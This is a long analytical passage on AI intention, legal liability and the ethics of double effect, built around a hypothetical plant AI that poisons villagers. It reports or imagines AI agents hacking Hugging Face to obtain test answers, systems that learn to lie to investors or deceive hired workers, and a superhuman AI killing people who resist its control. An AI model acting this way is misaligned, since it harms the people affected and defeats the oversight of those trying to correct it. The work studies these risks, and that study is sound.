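The presumption about foreseeable consequences would treat nearly every poisoning at the plant as intended. In version C, where the deaths are a by-product of dumping waste, a court would presume that the AI intended them even if it had put their probability at only 0.2. The court might presume the same if the AI had forecast nothing but a competent engineer would have foreseen the danger. English murder law and the tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite are both much narrower because they require near certainty. The presumption may still be a sensible rule about who should pay. It would be a poor description of what the AI was doing, but Ayres and Balkin don't offer it as one.

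### Opaque systems and their makers' intent

Bathaee had already argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that legal tests based on intent would fail when applied to AI. He also thinks that programs have no intent, but he is mainly concerned that courts will be unable to establish the intent of the humans behind them.

A court can sometimes learn the purpose of an ordinary program's designer by reading the instructions or asking the programmer. Michael Coscia was the first person convicted of "spoofing", the offence of placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted the software to act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The software placed large orders and cancelled them within milliseconds, or as soon as anyone began to fill them.

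Bathaee contrasts this with an imaginary trading system built from neural networks. Its designer gives it market data, news feeds and a Twitter account, and tells it only to maximise profit. It learns to place orders and withdraw them, and to retweet news stories before and after it trades. A stock it trades crashes, the system profits, and investors sue for manipulation. The designer replies that he never meant it to do any of this and was surprised that it had learned to retweet. If the law requires proof that he intended to move prices, he will almost always win. Bathaee finds this especially worrying because the laws with the harshest penalties often require intent.

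He adds that nobody may be able to prove why the system sent a particular retweet. This seems too pessimistic, since investigators could run the system in a simulated market where retweets had no effect on prices and see whether it eventually stopped sending them. But even if this experiment revealed the system's aim, the investors' case would still fail, because the legal test concerns the designer's aim.

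Bathaee's solution is a sliding scale that depends on how closely people supervise the AI and how well they can understand its decisions.

| | Transparent AI | Black-box AI |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation | Courts ask whether the human was justified in relying on it |
| Less supervision | Courts ask whether its owners took reasonable care in testing, constraining and monitoring it | Its creator or user bears the risk, and deploying it at all may have been negligent |

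A trader who keeps using a system that constantly places and cancels orders, without investigating, might be wilfully blind to the spoofing. A court could convict him without determining what the system intended.

### Keepers of wild animals

A victim may find it hard to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the victim would have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing an advanced model, and then show that the developer fell short. Even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, and they hold most of the evidence.

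Weil therefore argues for strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Tort law already imposes this on activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, including blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. In an example from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, a man whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand must compensate her even if he had built a good fence. Weil puts frontier AI development in the same category because substantial risk remains after developers take reasonable precautions.

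Bathaee opposes strict liability as a general rule. He argues that developers who cannot foresee what an AI will do cannot take the right precautions or buy the right insurance, and that the prospect of a ruinous judgment would leave the market to large companies. He accepts strict liability only for the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous medical procedures.

The argument from foresight is weaker than it seems, because people can reduce a risk without foreseeing the particular harm. A tiger's owner doesn't know whom it will bite, but he can strengthen the fence or decide not to keep a tiger. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, also argues that a novel or obscure causal pathway should not excuse an AI developer. Bathaee's objection about small companies is stronger, since Weil would raise their costs by requiring liability insurance. Weil also concedes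 that some risks are too large to insure. He suggests that a developer who takes such a risk but causes only a small harm should pay punitive damages scaled to the uninsurable risk.

Weil also considers a reform in which the law would treat AI systems as having duties of their own and hold companies liable for them as it holds employers liable for their staff. An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A nightclub has to pay if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, a company would be liable for an AI's misconduct while pursuing the task the company had assigned, but probably not for misconduct while pursuing an unintended goal it acquired in training. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable under this rule for its agents' 2026 break-in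 at the AI company Hugging Face, because they were pursuing the high test score that OpenAI had told them to get.

At the plant, this rule would make the company liable in version B, where the AI kills the petitioners to keep production going, and in version C. In version A, where the AI wants the villagers dead for its own reasons, the company might owe nothing. That would be perverse, because the company's best defence would be that it had trained a machine that likes killing people, and the villagers' families would have to prove that the AI was only trying to make more product. Strict liability avoids this because it makes a tiger's keeper liable for the harm the tiger does, whatever its motive.

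The bouncer rule is also a problem for Ayres and Balkin, who cite the same doctrine as a model for AI. Bathaee quotes the modern American version, which covers an employee's intentional wrong if its purpose was at least partly to further the employer's business. A court that took literally the claim that AI agents have no intentions could not apply this test. It would have to ascribe purposes to them or hold the company liable for everything they did.

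### Crimes without a criminal

Criminal law cannot close the gap as easily, because most serious crimes require mens rea. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform, gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors without human review. The system learns that investors are more likely to sign agreements if it makes false statements about the company's products. In England it is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to induce an agreement. The AI cannot commit the offence because it is not a legal person. The company did not know about the statements, so nobody is guilty unless prosecutors can prove that the company was reckless, meaning that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably.

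Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms caused by machines whose behaviour their makers can neither predict nor control. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor used the narrower phrase "hard AI crime" in the title of a 2024 article. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) discusses such crimes at length. In these cases, an AI does something that would be criminal in a person, and no human criminal behind it is "practically or legally identifiable". That description covers both a guilty person whom the police cannot find, such as a murderer who hides behind an anonymous account, and a party that is easy to find but may not be guilty, such as the investors' company.

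Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes how both problems could arise when AI agents hire people. An agent with a credit card can already use an online labour platform to pay someone, whom Krook calls a "tasker", to drive a van or photograph a building. In one of his scenarios, the user has a lawful aim and the agent turns to crime to achieve it. In another, nobody knows who the user is. In the last, a user orders a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire taskers, which spreads the work so widely that responsibility is hard to trace.

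Suppose the plant's AI hires a driver to empty some drums into the river and tells him they contain water treatment chemicals. Lawyers call the driver an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out a crime without knowing it. Ordinarily the person who deceived him would be guilty of the killings, but here the AI deceived him, so there may be no one to convict.

Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 with a crossbow. When he told his chatbot companion that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." Krook thinks a human who had said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts treat even very slight encouragement as enough. But an accessory must also intend to encourage the crime, and a chatbot built to be agreeable might have praised a plan to run a marathon in much the same way. No court could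 convict either the chatbot or the AI that deceives the driver, but only the latter is organising a crime, because it chooses what to tell the driver according to what will get the drums emptied.

Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing the AI itself is at least a coherent idea. The law already punishes corporations, which have no minds of their own, and some offences require no guilty mind. They argue that punishing an AI might deter crime and express public condemnation, and need not mean punishing anyone more than they deserve. But they conclude that it could have significant drawbacks and would require radical legal changes. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

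Their comparison with corporations has a weakness. Shruti Rajagopalan notes, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders. These people can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without such a person, so making it a legal person would not by itself give a court anyone to summon. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, doubt that incentives and penalties designed for people are the right way to control software. They would rely more on engineering, for example by limiting what an agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other companies' systems.

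Krook also finds punishing AI unsatisfying. He would hold users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and create offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. These measures would close much of the gap, but they would also convict some people who did nothing blameworthy, such as a tasker who should have been suspicious but wasn't. The Law Commission is more cautious. It points out that nobody is liable for many harms that don't involve AI, so a gap justifies reform only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

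### Goal-directedness as a proxy for intent

Two papers from 2026 accept that AI systems are not culpable but argue that courts should still look at what the systems were trying to do. In one of them, *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that a court examine an AI's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then graph how the people, companies and AI systems involved had influenced one another, and use the graph to divide responsibility among the humans. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and say it doesn't make the AI a person.

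In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was too general to make him directly liable for the copying, and he neither knew about it nor could supervise it. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. The AI's independence therefore protects everyone involved from liability. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past this independence to the human choices that shaped what the AI did.

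In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate the question of whether an AI is a legal person from who is responsible for its conduct. They propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and apply their framework to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider.

Unlike Ayres and Balkin's presumption, Mukherjee and Chang's scheme separates aim from foresight, so it could distinguish version B of the poisoning from version C. Inferring a human's fault from the AI's goal is difficult. If tests showed that the plant's AI had aimed at the petitioners' deaths, they would not show that its owners had wanted anyone dead. They might show that the owners had rewarded the AI for output without penalizing it for harm, or had ignored earlier signs of what it would do to protect production. These would be the owners' own failures,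 and a court would still need evidence of them.

### Blame and aim

Even if AI systems cannot be guilty, they may still aim at things, so the distinction between ends, means and by-products may apply to them literally. The law already recognises that someone can act on purpose without being guilty. English courts cannot convict a child under ten, but an eight-year-old who trips his brother to get the last biscuit has done it on purpose. A tiger that stalks its keeper is not to blame either, but the keeper still needs to know that it is stalking him, because a tiger that wants to reach him will look for a gap in the fence.

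In another of the Law Commission's examples, a household robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. It may have mistaken the child for rubbish, or it may have worked out that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess. In this report's terms, the injury would be a by-product of tidying in the first case and a means to a clean house in the second. This difference may not matter for a negligence claim, because injury to an infant is a foreseeable risk of such a robot "for whatever reason", and the makers' liability will probably depend on whether they took reasonable precautions.

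What the robot was trying to do matters a great deal to the engineers who have to repair it. If it mistook the child for rubbish, they should improve its ability to recognise children, but if it was trying to stop the child from making a mess, that improvement would help it find the child.

Ayres and Balkin could reply that talk about an AI's aims distracts courts from the people who profit from the AI. This is a real risk, because a company would often like to blame its software. It gives courts a reason to be careful about how they use evidence of an AI's aims, but it doesn't show that the AI has none.

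Finding out whether a particular system has such aims requires examining it. Ayres and Balkin's example of the invented crimes fits their description well, because nothing in it suggests that the model was trying to damage the man's reputation. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of producing plausible text. In the Law Commission's investor example, the system makes false statements *because* they persuade people to sign. If they had not had that effect during training, the system would have had no reason to learn them. The two systems may be equally blameless, and a court applying objective standards could treat their owners alike. But a warning label might be a partial remedy for the first system, while it would not change what the second had learned.

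Even courts that judge only the humans may have to consider what the AI was trying to achieve. Weil's punitive damages depend on how much worse things could have gone, and he suggests that the risk in the Hugging Face case may have been small because the agents apparently wanted only the test answers. Reasonable care also depends on the danger. A sensor downstream might be enough if the plant's owners learned that their AI sometimes misjudged where the waste would go, but a reasonable owner would shut the AI down if it had started looking for ways to silence the petitioners.

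## Whether intention matters to victims or only for prediction

Engineers want to know what the plant's AI was aiming at because its aim helps predict what it will do next. The villagers' families might also want to know because they might think their relatives suffered a worse wrong if the AI made use of their deaths than if it dumped waste without regard for them. Some philosophers deny this even when the killer is human. If they are right, an intention to kill is mainly evidence about the killer's future conduct, and that evidence may be just as good when the killer is a machine with no attitude toward anyone.

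### Thomson's bomber

The best-known argument for this view comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, sets it out in order to dispute it. A pilot fighting a just war asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital, knowing that the explosion will destroy both. We could reply that he may if he is aiming at the facility, but not if he is aiming at the children to terrorise the enemy. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes. She thinks the reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as what the bombs will destroy, and that the pilot can't discover them by examining his own mind.

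Thomson also believes that people think otherwise because they confuse whether an act is permissible with what it reveals about the person who does it. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon describes her example of a doctor who dislikes a dying patient. The only drug that will relieve the patient's pain will also kill him, and the doctor gives it with relish. The doctor's motive shows that she is a bad person, but it would be absurd to make the patient wait for a kinder doctor to come on duty.

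Frances Kamm makes a similar point about the victims. In a passage that McMahan quotes, she assumes that a raid would be permissible for a pilot who aimed at the facility. She thinks the people it kills have no right that the pilot act only for the right reason, because his bad reason doesn't affect *them* in a way that gives them grounds to object. At the plant, none of the three poisonings is permissible, so the families have a serious complaint in every version. But if Kamm is right, their complaint is the same whether the deaths were an end, a means or a by-product.

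McMahan replies that nobody has to introspect to decide what is permissible. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually decides what is permissible first and forms an intention afterwards. A terror bomber who already has his reason may still want to know whether he can act on it, and the sensible answer is no, because frightening parents is not an acceptable reason to kill their children.

McMahan also doubts that a victim's rights depend only on what happens to the victim. He imagines an innocent man whom an enemy is about to murder. You could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you are permitted to let him die. His organs could save several other people, but the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the man in the head yourself at about the moment when he would have died anyway. He is no worse off than if you had let the murder go ahead,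 yet he seems to have had a right that you not kill him. Most of Thomson's allies accept that killing is worse than letting die, though this difference also concerns the agent and need not affect what happens to the victim. McMahan argues that they therefore can't reject the relevance of intention just because it concerns the agent.

This is a good reply to Kamm's argument, but it shows only that intention *could* matter to victims. Moschella mentions a more direct challenge from Uwe Steinhoff, who argues that the usual pairs of examples differ in more than the agent's intention. When he holds everything else constant, he sees no intuitive difference in what is permissible.

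McMahan himself gives intention little weight in deciding which harms to prevent. He thinks a commander may send a skilled pilot who wants to kill the children instead of an incompetent one who wants to destroy the facility. He would also save 101 people from stumbling off a cliff rather than save 100 others from murderers about to push them off it. But he assumes that the murderers will be confined afterwards. Otherwise, their intentions would matter a great deal, because they could go on to push other people off cliffs.

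### Scanlon on meaning and prediction

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) treats this predictive role as one of the main ways intention matters. In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Lillehammer (2010) explains that Scanlon separates two questions. The deliberative question is whether an agent may do something, which depends on whether a principle that nobody could reasonably reject allows it. The critical question is whether the agent took the right considerations into account when deciding. If you break a promise for selfish reasons, your selfishness is a fault in how you decided, but the act is normally wrong because you promised.

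An intention has *predictive significance* when it affects the likely consequences of an act. If you break a promise in order to hurt someone, that person has reason to expect further harm from you. An act's *meaning* is the significance, for the people involved, of the agent's willingness to do it for a particular reason. *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard's review of Scanlon's book, illustrates the difference between meaning and permissibility with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but the man he spares would be unwise to think of him as a friend.

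Another of Thomson's examples shows that an act can be permissible even when the intention behind it predicts future harm. Alfred wants to hasten his sick wife's death and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson says that he may surely give it to her. McMahan answers that "permissible" has several senses, since an act can be permissible given the facts but not given what the agent believes. On either view, nobody should leave Alfred in charge of his wife's medicines after she recovers, because he may try to kill her again. If the plant's AI released a compound to kill the villagers and happened to cure them of a disease, its owners would have equally good reason to shut it down.

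Scanlon still has to explain why terror bombing is wrong. Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019), a set of course notes, quotes his answer from a later essay. In war, deadly force is permissible only if it is very likely to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and those who use it minimise the harm to civilians and keep it in proportion. A raid that only kills civilians brings no such advantage, so it is wrong whatever the pilot intends. The notes object that getting the enemy to surrender looks like a military advantage too. To exclude it, Scanlon would need to explain why an advantage gained by frightening civilians doesn't count. A defender of double effect would say that this reintroduces the distinction between means and side effects.

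Scanlon also argues that questions of permissibility apply only to options we can choose between, and that we can't choose what to see as a reason. McMahan thinks this argument has a very implausible implication. Suppose a man could save a stranger with almost no sacrifice, but has nothing to gain by it and doesn't see her life as a reason to act. On Scanlon's view, he apparently can't choose to save her, so it can't be wrong for him to let her die.

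Lillehammer raises a different objection, that some acts are wrong because of the intention behind them. Suppose you tell someone's friends, in front of her, that the judges threw her out of a talent contest in disgust. The story is true, and she would have admitted it if anyone had asked, but you tell it only to humiliate her. Scanlon could say that you took advantage of her vulnerability, or that your intention shows that you are a bully who will do it again. Lillehammer thinks neither explanation is needed, because anyone who understands that this was a deliberate humiliation already knows what was wrong with it.

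If a program posted the same story because such stories attract clicks, the woman might be just as embarrassed, and she could fairly complain about the people who run the program. But it would be odd for her to resent the program for contempt it does not have. Lillehammer's example therefore suggests that intention sometimes matters to human victims for its own sake, and that this part of the wrong may be missing when the agent is a machine.

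### The wrong of being used

The main argument that victims have a further complaint is that the killer used them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that using people is often permissible, so the complaint must be about a particular kind of use. Killing someone without their consent to benefit others is an obvious candidate.

The villagers in version B are obstacles to the AI, and it's debatable whether someone who removes an obstacle is using it. A clearer case of use would be an AI that poisons ten villagers so that the rest will be too frightened to continue their petition. Another AI's waste might happen to kill ten villagers and frighten the rest, although the AI wanted neither result. The deaths and the fear are the same in both cases, but only the first AI uses them. Kamm (2004), in *Failures of Just War Theory*, notes that killing of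 the first kind has two sets of possible victims, the people killed and the people whom the killer deliberately terrorises. She also reports Warren Quinn's idea that treating people as available for our use adds a wrong to the harm.

Victor Tadros bases a theory of punishment on a similar idea, the means principle, which forbids using people as a means, with limited exceptions. *Wrongdoing Without Motives* (Walen, 2012) examines this principle in detail. Tadros treats using someone as multiplying the seriousness of the harm, so he would allow killing one person as a means of saving a million. On the subjective reading of "use", which Tadros prefers, I use you if I form a plan in which you serve as a tool. On the objective reading, I use you if you play the causal role of a means to whatever good might justify my act.

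Walen rejects the subjective reading because of cases like this one. A bystander can divert a trolley from five people onto one. She knows that saving the five would justify this, but she does it because she hates the one. Her motive is odious, yet it seems wrong to call her a murderer, as we would call someone who topples a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The subjective reading implies that her act is at least as bad, since she doesn't even act to save the five. Tadros suggested in reply that turning the trolley is a less serious kind of act because a well-motivated person could do it. Walen answers that this sorts acts by their causal pattern, as the objective reading does. He finds the objective reading implausible too, and defends a different principle about the causal roles that victims play.

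A machine without attitudes could satisfy either definition. The AI that poisons ten villagers to frighten the others may well have a plan, in the sense that it would try something else if the others were not frightened, and it would be using the ten as tools in that plan. Their deaths are also a causal means of keeping the plant open, although that goal hardly justifies them.

Whether this makes the wrong any worse depends on why being used is bad. If the extra wrong is the disrespect of someone who regards you as his to use, a machine that doesn't regard you as anything can't commit it, and the ten villagers lose part of their complaint. If the extra wrong is that you bear a burden so that others may benefit, the machine's attitudes don't matter, but the villagers' complaint is then better addressed to the company whose plant stays open. On neither view does it seem important to the villagers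 that the machine had a purpose.

Being harmed as a side effect may be no less insulting than being harmed as a means. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett says of someone who kills people as a foreseen side effect: "He is treating them as nothing; they play no part in his plan." Bennett considers this in a way worse than treating them as means. A villager might reasonably feel the same about version C, in which the AI would have acted the same way if she had never existed.

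Kamm (2006) says in *Terrorism and Several Moral Distinctions* that one sign that someone is being wronged is that he is morally permitted to resist, even if this interferes with the goals that justify the act. By that sign, intention makes no difference to whether the villagers near the plant are wronged, since they are permitted to block the pipe in all three versions.

### The dog and the experiments

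Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, remarked in *The Common Law* (1881) that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." People often quote this to show that caring about intention is natural, but the dog's reaction has two possible explanations. The dog may resent the kick as an insult, or it may have learned that someone who kicks is likely to kick again, while someone who stumbles will probably be more careful. The second explanation would also apply to harm by a machine. If a robot lawnmower hits a dog by accident, the dog can avoid being hit again by staying off the grass, but this won't help if the mower steers towards dogs.

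Experiments suggest that people generally judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by outcomes. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues described dozens of situations to American participants, telling some that a person had acted and others that a machine had done the same thing. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the act was. In one scenario, an official or an algorithm facing a tsunami tries a risky plan to save everyone, and it fails. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly.

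One natural explanation is that participants gave the official credit for meaning well but saw no good will in the algorithm. That would fit the view that victims are not insulted by what a machine aims to do. But Hidalgo and colleagues asked people to judge written scenarios as bystanders, and someone whose family had died might judge differently. The scenarios also predate AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

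In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer told several hundred people about a person, a company or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked serious harm, and varied whether the harm occurred. Participants attributed recklessness to the robot about as readily as to the person or the company. They mostly didn't say that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a metaphorical sense, even when given that option. They also blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not, the opposite of what one would expect if people judged machines simply by outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have been reluctant to let the humans behind the robot escape responsibility.

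These studies show how people apply words for mental states to machines, but they can't establish whether machines have those states or whether anyone is right to resent a machine. They give courts a reason for caution, since jurors may find it easy to call an AI reckless without having decided what that means.

### Three systems that each kill 1,000 people

The argument that intention matters for prediction doesn't depend on resentment. Suppose three AI systems each run a mine beside a town of 1,000 people, and each does something that kills everyone in the town. If we give each system a simple scoring rule, we can work out what it would have done in other circumstances.

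The first system kills as an end and gains 1 point for each death. The second kills as a means. Its mine is worth 1,000 points, and the townspeople have a 20% chance of shutting the mine down, so the system would lose 200 points on average by leaving them alive. The third kills as a by-product. Its town has no power over the mine, but the system would lose 40 points by disposing of the waste safely. The second and third systems give a very small weight to people's lives, losing 0.01 points for each death, or 10 for the whole town. None of the systems loses any other points for killing people who live nearby.

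All three therefore kill. The first gains 1,000 points by killing, the second gives up 10 points to avoid losing 200, and the third gives up 10 to avoid spending 40. Someone who saw only the death tolls could not tell them apart. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Kills as an end | Kills as a means | Kills as a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe disposal now costs 5 points | Kills | Kills | Disposes of the waste safely |
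| The people move 500 km away, where killing them would cost 50 points | Follows and kills | Follows and kills, if they can still shut the mine | Goes on dumping, and nobody dies |
| The people have at most a 0.5% chance of shutting the mine | Kills | Leaves them alone | Kills |

The first row concerns what each system would lose by sparing people. The third system would lose the points that safe disposal takes, and it stops killing once that falls below 10 points. The second would face the risk that those people pose to the mine, and the first would forgo 1,000 points by sparing the town. Reducing the points needed for safe disposal changes neither of these losses.

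Distance protects people from the third system because the harm depends on where they live. It protects them from the second only if that system would lose enough points by killing them. The second system loses 50 points by reaching them and another 10 by causing their deaths, which is still well below 200. If reaching them lost it 250 points, it would leave them alone, but the first system would still pursue them.

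The last row is uncomfortable for anyone who wants people to be able to control AI. With only a 0.5% chance of interference, the second system expects to lose 5 points by leaving the townspeople alive, less than the 10 it would lose by killing them, so they are safe from it because they are nearly powerless. Conversely, if the third system's town gained a 20% chance of shutting the mine, that system would have a reason to kill even if safe disposal were free. An AI that had killed only by accident or neglect could then start to kill on purpose without any change in its values. Because the category depends on the situation as well as the system, a system's past harms may be a poor guide to what it will do once people start to resist it.

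Some of this agrees with what moralists have long said about human killers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect suggests that Aquinas may have been warning that someone who aims at an attacker's death will fight more viciously than self-defence requires. The entry also assumes that people who regret causing harm will try to cause less of it. Here the 0.01 points per death serve the same function as regret, although nothing in the model feels regret.

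An intention can also be so restricted that it predicts nothing. *Analysing Terrorism* (2006), a report of a lecture by Kamm, describes her example of a "Baby-Killer Nation" that intends to kill non-combatants, but under conditions so tight that the intention makes no difference. An AI could similarly value deaths but only ever cause those that ordinary dumping would have caused anyway. It would behave like the third system in every row of the table. If only prediction mattered, its hidden aim would be irrelevant as long as the restriction held, though its owners would presumably want to know how reliable the restriction was.

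### Whether an indifferent AI would spare humanity cheaply

A dispute about human extinction is largely about harms in the by-product column of the table. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone without hating anyone. It would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and it might also act to stop people from building a rival AI. Critics, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, reply that keeping humanity alive would take almost none of such an AI's resources, so even slight concern for people, or some prospect of gain from sparing them, might be enough for it to do so. Greenblatt accepts that many people could still die while an AI was taking control.

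An AI could lose very little by leaving us our sunlight. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so an AI that valued the sun's whole output at 1 would lose about 0.00000000045. If it lost nothing else, an AI that valued human survival more than that would leave us the sunlight.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is about $77, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, because a low price is not in itself a reason to pay. In the model above, if the third system gave deaths a weight of exactly zero, it would keep dumping even if safe disposal meant losing only a millionth of a point.

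The two sides disagree about whether an AI's concern for people would be zero or very small. Greenblatt and other critics think that training on human writing and human preferences might well leave some trace of concern. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such concern would keep people alive and well, since an AI with some odd preference about humans might find a better way to satisfy it than looking after the existing ones. The arithmetic shows how little concern the critics' argument requires, but not whether an AI would have it.

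The critics' argument relies heavily on the deaths being a by-product. If the AI instead thought surviving humans had a 1% chance of taking everything away from it, perhaps by building a rival, sparing them would mean an expected loss of 1% of everything it had. That is about 22 million times what it would lose by leaving them their sunlight. An AI could care enough about humans to spare them if it only wanted the sun's energy, but far too little to spare them if it saw them as a threat. The critics could reply that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone could probably disarm everyone instead, which would reduce the expected loss from sparing them. This is plausible once the AI is secure, but less so during a struggle for control, when disarming people might be slower or less reliable than killing them.

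If the AI wanted people dead as an end in itself, how much it had to give up to spare them would hardly matter. Even if it could leave them sunlight without giving anything up, that would not help them, because it would count their survival itself as a loss.

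## Whether people removed as obstacles are harmed as a means

When the plant's AI poisons the petitioners in version B, it needs them to stop petitioning, but it doesn't obviously need them dead. A month-long coma would also make them miss the council's vote. We could therefore say that the AI aims only to disable the petitioners, and that their deaths are a side effect. This sounds like an excuse, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it. The problem matters for AI safety because people who try to switch off or restrain a misaligned AI would be obstacles to it in the same way.

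### The cave, the craniotomy and the bomber

Philosophers call this the closeness problem. In Philippa Foot's version, potholers let a fat man lead the way out of a cave, and he gets stuck in its mouth with the others behind him. Flood water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. In a passage that Fischer, Ravizza and Copp quote in *Quinn on Double Effect* (1993), Foot imagines the party pleading that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this plea. But they would have trouble saying how close a harm must be to what someone literally aims at to count as part of the aim.

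The same difficulty arises in a real operation, craniotomy, in which a surgeon crushes the skull of a fetus so that it can pass through the birth canal, because the mother will otherwise die. The surgeon could say that he intends only to make the head smaller. As Pruss (2020) explains, Warren Quinn thought the traditional doctrine would have to accept this and permit the operation, which he found implausible. Defenders of the doctrine usually want to forbid craniotomy but allow a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, which also kills the fetus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar contrast between abortion and hysterectomy. It is hard to see why the death would be a means in one operation and a side effect in the other, and the entry reports that no clear resolution has emerged.

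Jonathan Bennett applied the argument to the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would still have worked if they came back to life after the war. In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) calls the idea behind this argument the narrow conception of an intended means, on which an agent intends as a means only what he believes is minimally necessary for his end. McMahan warns that double effect would then condemn very few killings, because hardly anyone's plan strictly requires another person to be dead.

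### Disabling an attacker

One reply is that death counts as intended whenever it is close enough to what the agent strictly intends. But this also rules out killings that many defenders of double effect want to allow. McMahan describes someone who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas hold that she may intend only to incapacitate the attacker, even though she knows that the flames will kill him, and McMahan finds this plausible. But if killing people is too close to making them seem dead for the bomber to intend only the latter, then killing the attacker is presumably too close to incapacitating him for her to intend only that.

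Her case is very similar to version B, except that the attacker is guilty and the villagers are innocent. Both she and the AI want to stop someone, and both use a method they expect to be fatal. Anyone who accepts Aquinas's account of self-defence will therefore find it awkward to insist that the AI must have intended the deaths.

In McMahan's second case, the attacker has to be stopped for longer. The same man has attacked repeatedly, and the defender shoots to kill him because a temporary injury would not keep him from coming back. Duration matters in the same way at the plant. If the AI only has to get past one vote, putting the villagers in a coma is enough, but if they can petition again every year, it needs them permanently incapacitated. The longer it needs them incapacitated, the fewer ways it has to do this without killing them.

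Moschella accepts a narrow conception of intention. She holds that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the shrapnel but does not intend to die, even if he is certain that he will. By the same reasoning, the AI might not intend the villagers' deaths. But Moschella also counts health as a basic good that nobody may intentionally damage, so deliberately putting the villagers in a coma would seem wrong on her view whether or not they died.

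This suggests a partial answer to the puzzle. In Version B, the AI poisons the villagers to make them helpless, which is itself a serious harm, so it harms them as a means even if their deaths are a side effect. It remains unclear whether their *deaths* are also a means.

We should be cautious about settling that by intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Shelly Kagan's observation that if someone else shoved the soldier on to the grenade, we would certainly say that this person intended the harm. Yet the soldier's body stops the shrapnel in the same way whether he jumps or is shoved. Our sense of what is "too close" may partly reflect disapproval, as judgments of intention appear to in Knobe's research on side effects.

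### Quinn's repair and its critics

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the question of closeness. On his version of double effect, it is enough that the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will in fact harm them. He called this direct agency. The agent deliberately involves the victims in something, and their involvement both furthers his purpose and contributes to their harm. In indirect agency, the agent either intends nothing of this kind for the victims or intends something that does not contribute to their harm.

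The terror bomber intends at least to hit the civilians with his bombs, which kills them, so he is a direct agent whether or not he intends their deaths. The surgeon who crushes the skull is also a direct agent, as are the potholers if they use the dynamite. The AI is a direct agent in version B, where it intends the villagers to swallow something that will disable them, but not in version C, where it intends nothing for them. Quinn thought that direct agency was sometimes permissible but needed a stronger justification, because it treats the victims as if they were available for the agent's purposes.

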